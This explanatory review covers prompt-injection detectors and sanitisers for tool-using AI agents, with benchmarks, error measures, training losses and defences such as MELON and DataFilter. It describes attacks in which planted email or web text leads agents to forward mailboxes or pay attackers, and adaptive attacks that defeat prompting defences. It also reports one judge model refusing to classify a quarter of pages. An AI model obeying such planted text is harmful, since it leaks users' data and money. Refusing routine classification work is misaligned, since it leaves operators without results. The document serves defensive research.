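# Prompt-injection detectors and input sanitisers: false positives against residual attack success

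## What are prompt-injection detectors and sanitisers, and how are they measured?

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools. It can search a mailbox, open a web page, query a database or make a payment, and it reads what each call returns (the tool output) before taking the next step. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in content an AI system reads as data, in order to redirect the system. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent or its user, only a way to write something the agent will later read.

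Detectors and sanitisers are defences that work on this text before it reaches the agent. A detector labels a text as injected or clean and withholds what it flags. A sanitiser deletes or rewrites the suspected instructions and passes on the rest. Either can interfere with harmless text or let an attack through, and tuning a defence to reduce one error usually increases the other.

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which a text submitted for translation overrode the instruction to translate it. A day later, Willison (2022) named the weakness "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The indirect form followed in 2023, and *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) credits Kai Greshake and colleagues with first describing it.

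### Why a model can take data for instructions

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any email it is given as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Tags mark where each role's text begins, and developers train models to use text under a tool tag, such as the email, as information without obeying it. But the tags are also tokens, and nothing in the model guarantees that it will ignore instructions in the text after a tool tag.

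Zverev and colleagues measured how well models separate instructions from data. They took harmless questions with one-word answers, such as the name for a group of crows, and placed each one once among the instructions, where a model should answer it, and once in the data, where a model should only process it. Their separation score is the share of questions answered among the instructions that the model left unanswered in the data. With plain prompts, nine models scored between 13% and 73%. A carefully chosen prompt raised GPT-4's score from 21% to 95%, but GPT-4 still answered hundreds of the questions placed in the data. All nine models are now obsolete, though their successors still take in instructions and data through the same channel.

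In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They used identical web text wrapped in different role tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. But on new text the probes responded mostly to style, so writing that sounded like a user's request registered as user text even under a tool tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

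Training may teach a model to recognise attacks without teaching it to track sources. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data designed to teach it which roles outrank others. They then inserted a sentence lifting the model's restrictions into either the user's message, which lacks the authority to lift them, or the developer's system prompt, which has it. The tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system prompt. The untuned model refused 100% and 74% of the time respectively, so its behaviour depended more on where the sentence came from.

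Databases once had a related weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Parameterised queries solved this by fixing the structure of the command before any outside text goes in. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the same solution does not work for prompt injection because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser separate code from data, and natural language has none. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that a model cannot prevent every injection if it represents instructions and data in the same vector space with no enforced separation. The proof leaves open how rare successful attacks can become, which is the practical question for any filter placed in front of a model.

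An injected chatbot with no tools can only give a bad answer. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that once a model can act, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. A model can also act on instructions it should ignore when there is no attacker. Zverev and colleagues show a simulated email client, built on a small Microsoft model, that was told to summarise messages and ignore any requests inside them. When a friendly note about a team event asked its recipient to send a confirmation, the client sent one.

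### One email, with and without a defence

Suppose a user asks an agent when an invoice is due. The agent searches the mailbox and finds one email. One sentence gives the due date, 14 March. Another asks the person paying to quote the invoice number, which is an ordinary request. A third, which an attacker planted, tells the agent to forward other messages from the mailbox to an outside address.

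| Defence | What the agent receives from the attacked email | What it receives from the same email without the planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | Date, payment request, planted instruction | Date, payment request |
| Detector, working as intended | Nothing, or a notice in place of the email | Date, payment request |
| Detector, in error | Date, payment request, planted instruction | Nothing, or a notice |
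| Sanitiser, working as intended | Date, payment request | Date, payment request |
| Sanitiser, in error | Some or all of the planted instruction, or a text without the date | A text without the date or the payment request |

With no defence, the agent may report the due date and ignore the injected instruction, or it may forward the mailbox. A detector that works prevents the theft, but the user does not learn the due date. Some detectors block more than the one email. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a simulated environment for testing agents, includes a detector that aborts the agent's whole run when it flags a tool output. A sanitiser is appealing because it can remove the injected instruction and keep the date.

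The payment request makes the example hard because it is harmless but is phrased as a command and concerns money. A rule that removed every imperative sentence would remove it too. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, point to the same difficulty in AgentDojo's data, where one email is a to-do list made of imperatives. Removing the payment request does no harm if the user wants only the due date, but a user who has asked the agent to pay the invoice may need it.

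Other defences leave the text as it is. Defensive prompting puts delimiters around tool output or repeats the user's request after it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates delimiters, role labels and warnings as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. A defender with access to a model's weights can train it to be more likely to resist injections, and *ASIDE* (2025) changes the architecture so that data and instructions get separate embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. Another approach is to limit what the agent may do, on the assumption that some injections will get through. AgentDojo's tool filter, for example, makes the agent choose its tools before it reads any untrusted text, so an agent that chose only tools for reading email cannot send any. With the filter, attacks succeeded in 7.5% of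 cases, but in 17% of cases the tools needed for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack. David C would put more weight on such limits than on keeping malicious text out.

### What the measures count

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean texts that a detector flags. If it flags 20 of 1,000 clean emails, its FPR is 2%. Recall is the share of injected texts that it flags, so flagging 180 of 200 injected emails gives a recall of 90%. Many detectors give each text a score and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold set by whoever deploys the detector. With a lower threshold, the same detector might flag 194 of the 200 injected emails and 60 of the 1,000 clean ones, for a recall of 97% at an FPR of 6%. Each combination of recall and FPR is called an operating point. A recall figure is of little use without its FPR, because lowering the threshold can raise both. Over-defence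 refers to false positives that occur because harmless text resembles an attack in wording, position or topic, as the payment request does.

These figures describe the detector alone. The usual security measure for the agent as a whole is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked tasks in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. If an undefended agent forwards the mailbox in 40 of 100 attacked tasks, the ASR is 40%. If a defence cuts that to 5 tasks, the residual attack success is 5%.

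ASR needs to be reported with a measure of usefulness, since an agent that does nothing has an ASR of zero. Benign utility is the share of user tasks completed when there is no attack. An agent might complete 80 of 100 tasks without the defence and 74 with it. Utility under attack is the share completed when an injection is present. A detector and a sanitiser can differ widely on this measure even if both stop every attack. The agent might complete only 15 of 100 tasks with a detector that withholds the email, but 70 with a sanitiser. Debenedetti and colleagues use a stricter version, in which a task counts only if the agent also avoids every side effect the attacker wanted.

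Attack success rate (ASR) depends on both the detector's recall and how often the agent follows the injections the detector misses. A detector with 90% recall misses 10 of 100 injections, and if the agent follows only four of those, the ASR is 4%.

FPR suits a detector because a detector gives a yes or a no. A sanitiser returns a text, so its errors depend on which words it removed or changed and whether the task needed them. Removing a greeting does no harm, but removing an account number can make a payment fail. Removing or altering harmless text that the task needs is called false deletion, and it shows up mainly as lost utility. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports an FPR of 0.00% for its sanitiser on AgentDojo. Yet its examples of lost utility include a clean bill, much like the invoice above, that asks for a bank transfer. The user had told the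 agent to pay it, but the sanitiser treated it as unsafe. A sanitiser with a reported FPR of zero can evidently still cause tasks to fail, so benign utility is the safer measure.

All of these numbers also depend on whether the attack is static or adaptive. A static attack is a fixed text written without regard to the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the text in response to how the defended system behaves. A defence that stops most static attacks can still fail against adaptive ones. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested two prompting defences on AgentDojo and found ASRs as low as 1% with the benchmark's static attacks. An automated search that adapted to each defence raised the ASR above 95% for both.

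The result of an adaptive attack is hard to interpret unless we know what access and computing power the attacker had. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who know the model's weights, those who see its output probabilities and those who see only its final output. They allow all three ample computing power because, they argue, a defence that can be broken in a day on rented processors offers no lasting security.

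### The AgentDojo benchmark

Most published figures for detectors and sanitisers come from AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues with four simulated environments that contain dummy data and working tools. User tasks are requests such as paying a bill, and injection tasks are attacker goals such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment.

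| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals, first version | Attacked cases, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Later studies use 949 attacked cases with the same 97 user tasks. Much of the increase, perhaps all of it, came from *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a US government version of the code that added Workspace attacks aimed at bulk data theft and has since been merged into the original. Eight more attacker goals across the 40 Workspace tasks would account for exactly the 320 extra cases. If that is where they came from, Workspace makes up 59% of the larger version, and an average ASR depends heavily on office email and calendar tasks.

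Ordinary program code scores each run by checking the simulated environment afterwards to see whether the money moved or the message went out. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that the planted text sits inside realistic content such as an email body, and that the benchmark also runs each attacker goal as an ordinary user task to check that the agent is capable of it. Otherwise, an agent could have a low ASR only because it is too weak to carry out the attacker's goals. In the original tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack.

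The benchmark has flaws that especially affect utility. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that the planted text sometimes overwrites information the user's task requires, so no defence could make the task succeed. They also found that some scoring rules fail a completed task because the agent sent an extra message. After they fixed these flaws, an undefended agent's utility under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%.

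A residual ASR is best read against the undefended figure in the same paper, because baselines vary between papers. For the same stock attack on an undefended agent, Bhagwatkar and colleagues report an ASR of 57.7%, while Wang, Chen and colleagues report 42.2%. Both teams ran GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in different releases, so neither baseline is much of a guide to how often a current model would obey the same text. AgentDojo's tasks are also fairly short. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, with longer workflows in which third parties supply instructions that help with the task. A defence that strips out every embedded instruction would do worse on AgentDyn because it would remove the helpful ones too.

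## How does a detector decide that a text contains an injection?

Most detectors read only the text they have to judge, such as an email or a web page, and classify it by its wording or by whether it gives an instruction at all. They don't see the user's request, so they can't check whether an instruction in the text fits it. For example, such a detector has to treat the payment request in an invoice email the same way whether the user wants the invoice paid or only wants the due date. A smaller group of detectors also uses the user's request or the agent's behaviour.

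### Small fine-tuned classifiers

In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) reviewed open-source tools and found three methods in wide use: hand-written patterns, lookups against a store of past attacks, and small language models fine-tuned to classify text. Classifiers are better than patterns at detecting attacks with new wording.

Many of these classifiers start from DeBERTa, an encoder model that turns a whole text into vectors at once and does not generate text. Developers add a final layer that converts the vectors into two scores, one for "injection" and one for "clean", and train the model on labelled examples of both. The trained model then outputs the probability that a given text contains an injection.

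The security company Protect AI released the second version of its DeBERTa classifier in 2024. Akinrele and Gowda (2026) tested it in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* as part of LLM Guard, a toolkit that scans the inputs and outputs of language models. Meta released Llama Prompt Guard 2 in 2025, in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters. There is little public information about how the two companies trained these models. Li and Liu (2024) found in *InjecGuard* that Protect AI had released its model without the training data or implementation details, and Munirathinam notes that no peer-reviewed paper describes Prompt Guard 2.

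Outsiders therefore have to infer from tests what Prompt Guard 2 responds to. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a detector that treats any instruction as malicious, but the paper's own results suggest that it is more selective. In tests on synthetic tool outputs from eight domains, it flagged almost none of the clean outputs, although about half of them contained helpful instructions, and it caught between 0% and 30% of the planted instructions, depending on the domain. It probably responds to the overt wording of known attacks and passes instructions that sound ordinary.

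Overt wording can also lead a classifier to flag harmless text. If the word "ignore" is far more common in the attacks than in the clean training texts, a classifier can do well in training just by reacting to that word. Li and Liu gave Protect AI's model a programmer's question about whether it was safe to ignore a warning, and the model labelled it an injection. Most of the model's attention, a measure of how heavily it draws on each token, went to "ignore".

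Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) built their own DeBERTa classifier, PIGuard, to reduce this bias. It first appeared as InjecGuard. The training set combined 20 public datasets, with 61,089 clean texts and 15,666 injections. Because attacks in formats such as CSV files were scarce, they had GPT-4o mini write 435 more across 17 formats, including email and HTML.

After a first round of training, one method fed the classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token that the classifier flagged revealed a bias. GPT-4o mini then wrote 1,000 harmless texts for the training data, each built around a random combination of one, two or three of those tokens. The method needs no hand-made list of trigger words, but testing single tokens can't find a bias towards a phrase, a topic or a position in the text.

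### Training on matched pages

If most of the attacked pages in a training set are forum posts and most of the clean ones are news articles, a classifier could get most labels right by learning to recognise forums. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training on pairs, each made up of a page with an injection and a clean copy with the same links, buttons and help text. The dataset has 38,675 pairs, of which 29,500 are for training. Across the whole dataset, 32,187 pairs use an injection that a deployed browser agent encountered on a live website between September 2025 and September 2026.

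The result is BrowseSafe-Guard, a pair of detectors with 800 million parameters each, one for text and one for screenshots. For each pair of pages, training minimises this loss:

L(x⁺, x⁻) = ½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · Softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

- x⁺ is the attacked page and x⁻ is its clean copy.
- f(x) is the detector's logit for page x, a raw score that can be any number. The probability of injection is 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x))), so a logit of 0 means 50%.
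- BCE(f(x), y) is the binary cross-entropy, or minus the logarithm of the probability that the detector gives to the correct label y. The label is 1 for an attacked page and 0 for a clean one.
- Softplus(z) is ln(1 + e^z), a smooth version of "z if z is positive, otherwise 0".
- m is the margin by which the attacked page should outscore its copy, here 0.5.
- λ is the weight of the ranking term, 0.75 for the text detector and 0.5 for the screenshot detector.

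The two cross-entropy terms train the detector to label each page separately, because in use it has no clean copy for comparison. The last term trains it to score the attacked page above its clean copy. This term is large when the copy scores as high as the attacked page and close to zero when the attacked page scores much higher.

A detector that had learned only page topic would give both pages in a pair the same score. Whatever that score was, the ranking term would stay at Softplus(0.5), about 0.97. The cross-entropy part would be lowest at a logit of 0, where it equals 0.69. With λ at 0.75, the total loss could never fall below about 1.42. A detector that gave the attacked page a logit of 2 and the copy a logit of −2 would have a loss of about 0.15. It could do this only by using something other than topic, which is the same on both pages. The pairing matters more than the ranking term,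 because a topic-only detector would do no better than chance even with the cross-entropy terms alone.

Matching can't remove cues in the injection itself. In 24.4% of the pairs, the injection shares no language with its page, most often because it is English text on a page in another language. A detector could learn to flag such mixtures. Chen and colleagues used an existing classifier and 25 text patterns to pick candidate pages from live websites, then had three large models vote on whether each page contained an injection. Attacks that these filters fail to recognise are missing from the live-website data.

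In use, the text detector splits a page into overlapping windows of 512 tokens and takes the highest window score as the page's score. An injection at the bottom of a long page therefore counts as much as one at the top. However, a long clean page is more likely to be flagged by mistake than a short one, because it has more windows that could score too high.

### A general model as judge

A large general-purpose model can act as a detector without further training. The operator writes a prompt that defines an injection, adds the text and asks whether the text contains one. Chen and colleagues set up sixteen models this way. They told each model to prefer "safe" unless malicious intent was clear, and gave it the page without the user's task. All but one returned a 0 or a 1 with a short explanation.

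When a model used as a judge answers only yes or no, the operator has no threshold to adjust and has to rewrite the prompt to make the judge stricter. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, asked GPT-4.1 mini for a probability instead. This lets the operator set a threshold, but any threshold will flag either all or none of the texts that share the same probability.

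Detecting an injection and resisting it are separate abilities, so a model called separately as a detector can catch injections that it would follow as an agent. Chen and colleagues tested fifteen models in both roles on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, it flagged the same page when asked to classify it.

The design still assumes that the text can't hijack the judge. Debenedetti and colleagues scored AgentDojo with ordinary code because of that risk. The design is also expensive. Chen and colleagues put the cost of the strongest general models at $19 to $181 per 1,000 pages, against about $0.18 for BrowseSafe-Guard. A judge may also refuse to give a verdict. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify 25% to 30% of the pages, so an operator using it would have to decide whether to count a refusal as a flag.

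### Known-answer detection

Known-answer detection uses a model's vulnerability to injections to detect them. The detector asks a second model, separate from the agent, to repeat a secret string and ignore the text that follows, which is the email or web page being checked. The model should repeat the string if the text is clean, but it may leave the string out if the text contains an injection and it follows that instead. The detector flags the text if the string is missing from the answer.

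An ordinary model is not ideal for this test because it sometimes resists the injection and repeats the string, which lets the attack through, and sometimes fails to repeat the string when the text is clean, which causes a false positive. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) therefore fine-tunes a detection model, Mistral-7B, to be easier to hijack. This is safe because the detection model has no tools and outputs only its answer to the test.

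They set up the training as a game against a simulated attacker. Let x be a clean text and x′ a text with an injection. K(x) is the detection model's cross-entropy loss on the secret string when it is given text x, so K is low when the model repeats the string. J(x′) is the loss of the model that the agent runs on, measured against the output the attacker wants, so J is low when the attack works. Training seeks the detection model that solves this minimax problem:

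minimise { average of max over x′ of [−K(x′) − α · J(x′)] + β · average of K(x) }

The inner maximum represents the simulated attacker, who looks for an injected text that passes the test (low K) and still redirects the agent's model (low J). The outer minimum represents the defender, who adjusts the detection model so that K is high on those injected texts and low on clean ones. The constant α sets how much weight the attacker puts on redirecting the agent, and β sets how much weight the defender puts on avoiding false positives.

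An exact solution is not feasible, so the training alternates between searching for attacks and updating the detection model. Each round uses one task from a pool as the attacker's goal and the rest as user tasks. The training procedure searches for injected texts that evade the current model, then updates the model on those texts and on clean ones. The simulated attacker has access to the secret string, which a real attacker would not have because the defender generates it at random.

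For DataSentinel, Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker's task differs from the user's. The detector is less effective when both tasks are the same, such as classifying a message as spam, because an attacker can then try to change the answer with misleading data and no instruction. They tested it on seven standard language tasks, such as summarisation and grammar correction, and found almost no false positives. Jia and colleagues tested it on tool outputs that included helpful instructions, and its FPR reached 46% and 48% in two of eight domains. These rates are consistent with the design, since a model trained to be easy to distract may also fail to output the string when the text contains a harmless instruction.

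### Running the agent twice

The decision can also rest on what the agent is about to do. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the observation that a hijacked agent's next action depends mostly on the injected text and very little on the user's request. Their detector tests for this at each step:

1. The agent proposes its next tool calls, based on the user's request, its earlier steps and the tool outputs so far. It doesn't carry them out yet.
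2. The same model receives the tool outputs again, merged into one text. In place of the user's request it gets a neutral one, to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
3. MELON stores any tool calls from this masked run in a cache and keeps them for later steps, because the masked run may reach the planted instruction before the real run does.
4. MELON converts each proposed call and each cached call into a short description, and an embedding model turns the descriptions into vectors. If the similarity between any proposed call and any cached call exceeds 0.8, MELON flags the step.

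With the attacked invoice, the masked run would probably try to forward the mailbox. If the real agent only reports the due date, nothing matches and the user gets an answer. If it also tries to forward the mailbox, the two calls match and MELON stops the agent before the email is sent. MELON compares only the recipients of emails, so the calls match even if the message text differs.

Zhu and colleagues decided against the simpler rule of flagging every tool call in the masked run, because many injections fail to divert the agent and the rule would interrupt tasks that were going well. When they compared the agent's whole response, including its text, instead of only its tool calls, the ASR on GPT-4o rose from 0.95% to 17.33%.

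MELON needs no training and no access to the model's weights, but it roughly doubles the cost of model calls. It assumes that the attacker's goal requires a tool call. Of 66 attacks that it missed, 48 reached their goal through the agent's written reply, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. It also assumes that the user has not asked the agent to follow instructions found in a tool output. All nine of its false positives on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks occurred when the user had asked for this. Zhu and colleagues regard these cases as real security risks, though a user who has asked an agent to pay a bill may disagree.

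The paper's title describes the defence as provable, but the proof applies to an extended version that uses n different neutral requests and averages the similarities. If the average similarity is μ_B for clean steps and μ_V for attacked ones, and the threshold θ lies between them, the chance of a false positive is at most exp(−2n(θ − μ_B)²) and the chance of a miss is at most exp(−2n(μ_V − θ)²). With 100 requests, averages of 0.3 and 0.7 and a threshold of 0.5, both bounds are about 0.0003. These bounds hold only if the n results are independent, but the runs are likely to fail together because they all use the same model on the same tool outputs. Making 100 extra runs per step would also take a lot of computation.

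### Reading a model's internal activity

A defender with access to a model's weights can look for signs of an injection in the model's internal activity. Jia and colleagues describe earlier detectors that track shifts in a model's activations or measure how far its attention moves away from the original instruction. Like known-answer detection, these methods test whether the text contains an instruction, so they can also flag helpful instructions.

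AlignSentinel compares a text with the user's request and sorts it into one of three classes: misaligned instructions, which try to override the request; aligned instructions, which are consistent with it; and non-instruction text. Only the misaligned class counts as an injection. If a user has asked an agent to pay an invoice, for example, an instruction in the text to quote the invoice number is aligned.

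The classifier takes attention weights as input. Each attention head in a language model assigns a weight to the link between a token and an earlier one, so a model with L layers and H heads per layer produces L × H weights for every pairing of a token in the tool output with a token in the user's request. The simpler of two versions averages these weights over all pairs and passes the result to a small neural network. The more accurate version runs each pair's weights through a small encoder before averaging, which preserves more detail. Both versions can distinguish misaligned texts because the attention weights from their tokens to the user's request are lower.

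GPT-4o wrote the training data, about 400 tool outputs for each of 80 simulated agents. Half of these outputs contain misaligned instructions, and the rest are split equally between the other two classes. Jia and colleagues trained on eight agents in each domain and tested on the other two. The better version caught 97% to 98% of the misaligned instructions in tool outputs, with a false positive rate of about 1%. GPT-4o also wrote the test cases, which may have made them easier, but the detector made almost no errors on the tool-use part of IHEval, a benchmark from another group.

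Training with three classes worked better than training with only two, "misaligned" and "everything else". Aligned and misaligned instructions often use similar words, so labelling them separately helps the classifier learn what distinguishes them. The role probes of Ye and colleagues responded more to a text's style than to its source, and detectors that rely on internal signals could have the same problem more generally.

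A detector can also use the user's request without access to a model's internals. The email detector by Hashmi and colleagues combines a text classifier with a check for tool actions that an email requests but the user did not.

### From a score to an operating point

The example below shows how the choice of threshold changes the operating point. One small classifier scores four emails, and all the scores are invented.

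| Email (invented scores) | Logit | Probability | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice with the planted instruction | 2.6 | 0.93 | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| The same invoice without it | 0.5 | 0.62 | Flag | Flag | Pass |
| Another invoice, with a less obvious planted instruction | 0.2 | 0.55 | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| A newsletter | −3.2 | 0.04 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

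At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches both attacks but also flags one of the two clean emails, so recall is 100% and the false-positive rate (FPR) is 50%. At 0.9, recall is 50% and the FPR is zero. A threshold of 0.6 is worse than either, with recall and FPR both at 50%. Classifying all four emails correctly would require a classifier that ranks them differently, because the payment request in the clean invoice gives it a higher score than one of the attacks.

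Published detectors show the same trade-off. The accuracy and F1 scores that Chen and colleagues report for BrowseSafe-Guard on Markdown pages imply a recall of about 94% at an FPR of 7.4%. At a stricter threshold, the FPR drops to 0.9% and recall to about 84%. *PIGuard onnx*, a third-party conversion of PIGuard, recommends a threshold of 0.9 because the default of 0.5 blocks too much harmless text. MELON is much less sensitive to its similarity threshold, and its ASR stayed at about 1% for values between 0.5 and 0.9.

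Neural networks tend to be overconfident, as Akinrele and Gowda point out, so a probability of 0.9 from a classifier doesn't mean that nine out of ten such texts are injections. A threshold therefore has to come from data. They chose theirs on a validation set and froze it before running the detectors on the test sets. They also report recall at fixed FPRs of 1%, 5% and 10%, since a detector can separate attacks from clean text well on average and still miss most attacks at an FPR low enough for daily use.

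A threshold can also work less well as attacks change. Hashmi and colleagues used data from LLMail-Inject, a two-phase public contest to attack an email assistant, to train a classifier that predicts which emails would get past the assistant's defences. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.82 when they split the training and test emails at random. It fell to 0.46 when they trained on the first phase and tested on the second. The best possible threshold for the second phase would have raised it to 0.65, so a little over half of the loss came from the threshold. The rest came from the classifier's scores, which separated successful attacks from failed ones less well.

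### What happens after a flag

The most drastic response to a detected injection is to stop the task, as all detectors did in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. The text detectors checked each tool output before the agent acted on it, so a perfect text detector would have ended every attacked task and left utility under attack at zero. MELON stops the task only when the agent is about to act on an injection. On GPT-4o, utility under attack averaged 59% with MELON and 21% with either of the two text detectors.

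A milder response is to withhold the tool output and let the agent continue. Chen and colleagues replaced each flagged page with a notice that the system had blocked it. The agent can then try another source if one exists. Withholding does little against an attacker who only wants the task to fail. In Chen and colleagues' test with adaptive attacks, 14 of the 862 successful attacks were on pages that the detector had blocked, and some of those succeeded by disrupting the task.

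The system can also ask a person. Hashmi and colleagues propose two thresholds for email agents. At the lower one, the system sends a message for review. At the stricter one, which is set to keep false positives rare, it blocks a risky tool action or asks the user to confirm it. Akinrele and Gowda suggest passing uncertain cases to a person or to a more expensive model. A classifier's score of 0.62 gives a person very little basis for a decision. Akinrele and Gowda's rule-based score records which rules a text matched. MELON can identify the exact tool call that raised the alarm, and a user who asked for a due date can easily tell that forwarding the mailbox was not part of the request.

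## How does a sanitiser remove an injection and keep the data?

Unlike a detector, a sanitiser has to decide where an injection starts and ends. Some sanitisers only delete words from the original text, so they add nothing new. Others have a language model rewrite the text, which can introduce words that weren't in the original.

### Fixed rules

The simplest sanitisers match patterns and use no model. Lim, Chang and Lee (2026), in *SPILLWAY*, describe rules that run on each tool output before the agent reads it. The rules delete forged role headers, which make part of an email look like a message from the system or the user, and they replace forged chat turns with a marker. They also put a placeholder in place of three other kinds of text:

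- anything inside the tags that AgentDojo's stock attack uses
- text that addresses the agent about its task or its answer, or that dictates a tool call
- a claim that a payee's bank account has changed, along with the new account number.

The rules don't take the user's request into account. In the invoice email, they should remove the planted instruction if its wording fits a pattern and leave the payment request because it addresses a person. When text addresses the agent, the rules remove everything from there to the end of that tool output, including the due date if it comes after the planted sentence. If the supplier really had changed banks, the rules would remove its announcement.

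The rule about tags fits one benchmark's attack, so SPILLWAY's results against that attack are weak evidence of how well it handles attacks worded differently. Besides applying the rules, SPILLWAY compares the recipient of each proposed action with the user's request and with structured fields in tool outputs, such as an email's sender. A second model can overrule some refusals, but never for a recipient that appears in text the rules removed. Without the rules, this second model approved a transfer to an attacker's account when the user had asked to pay a bill.

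Lim and colleagues clean the text even though the system checks every action, because an agent that has read an injection tends to keep pursuing the attacker's goal and neglect the user's. In a test with a small Qwen model, adding the rules to the check raised utility under attack by 10.5 percentage points in AgentDojo's Slack environment.

### Rewriting the tool output

A language model can detect an injection that no rule covers. The Tool-Output Firewall of Bhagwatkar and colleagues sends every tool output and the user's request to a prompted model. The prompt instructs the model to remove any injection that would make the agent do something unrelated to the request, to leave personal and sensitive information in place, and to keep the original format. The model returns a short explanation, a verdict on whether the original was safe, and the full sanitised text, but the agent receives only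 the sanitised text.

This design needs no training and has no threshold, and the tests used the same prompt for every model and benchmark. However, the model writes out each tool output in full, even when it is clean. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that, with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the defended agent produced 2.67 times as many output tokens as an undefended one. The design does not check that the harmless text comes back unchanged.

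*PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions two earlier defences that also rewrite text: paraphrasing, and retokenisation, which splits words into different tokens from usual. Both alter the whole text in the hope of weakening any attack it contains, without looking for an injection. According to *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026), paraphrasing often fails because the paraphrasing model carries out the injected task during the rewrite. The firewall's model runs a similar risk because it also reads the injection, though it has no tools to misuse.

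A sanitiser can also rewrite a sentence to keep its facts and drop its command. *VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for tool descriptions and for the messages tools return, such as errors. If a description contains a command to run a certain tool before anything else, the sanitiser rewrites the description as a neutral statement of what the tool does. Deleting the description would leave the agent without information it needs to choose a tool.

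### Finding the injection and deleting it

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, also use a prompted model, but their model writes out only the injection:

1. The model says whether the text contains an injection.
2. If it does, the model quotes the injection.
3. A program takes the words of the quotation and builds a regular expression, a search pattern that matches the same words in the same order with any characters between them.
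4. The program deletes the match and passes on the rest.

A text that the model judges clean goes through untouched. The pattern is loose because models often change spaces or punctuation when they quote.

An earlier method was less tolerant of copying errors. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, trained a model to reproduce the injection, then deleted the longest string that the model's output shared with the document. If the model dropped a comma halfway through the injection, only the text on one side of the comma would be deleted. They also tried splitting the document into sentences and deleting those that a detector flagged. This removed more injections overall, but the first method worked better on injections at the end of a document, where attacks are most effective.

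PromptArmor's pattern can still fail if the model adds words of its own. Wang and colleagues had this problem when they rebuilt PromptArmor without published code to work from. The model sometimes explained where the injection was, which made the matching less reliable, so they wrote a stricter prompt.

Their prompt also asks only about the data. Shi and colleagues say the model can use the user's task to spot an instruction that looks harmless by itself. Two papers can therefore both report results for "PromptArmor" even though only one version gives the model the user's request.

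Rewording the prompt can shift the balance between missed injections and false positives as much as changing a threshold does. When Shi and colleagues used GPT-3.5 without defining "prompt injection" in the prompt, it missed 60% of the injected tool outputs and flagged almost no clean ones. When they defined the term, it missed 16% and flagged 11% of the clean ones. Newer models did equally well with either prompt.

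### A filter trained to copy clean text

DataFilter, by Wang and colleagues, is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to copy a text and leave out any injection. It receives the user's request as well as the data. Training minimises this loss:

L(θ) = −log p_θ(x_clean | ⟨u, x⟩)

- θ stands for the filter's weights.
- u is the user's request and x is the untrusted data.
- ⟨u, x⟩ is the prompt that combines them, with a special token between the two.
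- x_clean is the data without the injection.
- p_θ is the probability that the filter assigns to exactly that output.

The filter writes one token at a time, so the loss is the sum of −log(probability) over the correct tokens. For most of the text, the correct token is the next one in the input. Where an injection begins, the correct token is the first one after it, so the filter learns to skip the injection.

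The training cases come from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions, about 19,000 of which come with some data to work on. To make an injected case, a script takes one example and inserts the instruction and data from another. For instance, it might take a request to summarise a hotel review and insert a request to translate a sentence into the review. The correct output is the review alone. With u_a and x_a for the first example and u′_a and x′_a for the second, the simplest case is:

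u = u_a, x = x_a + u′_a + x′_a, x_clean = x_a

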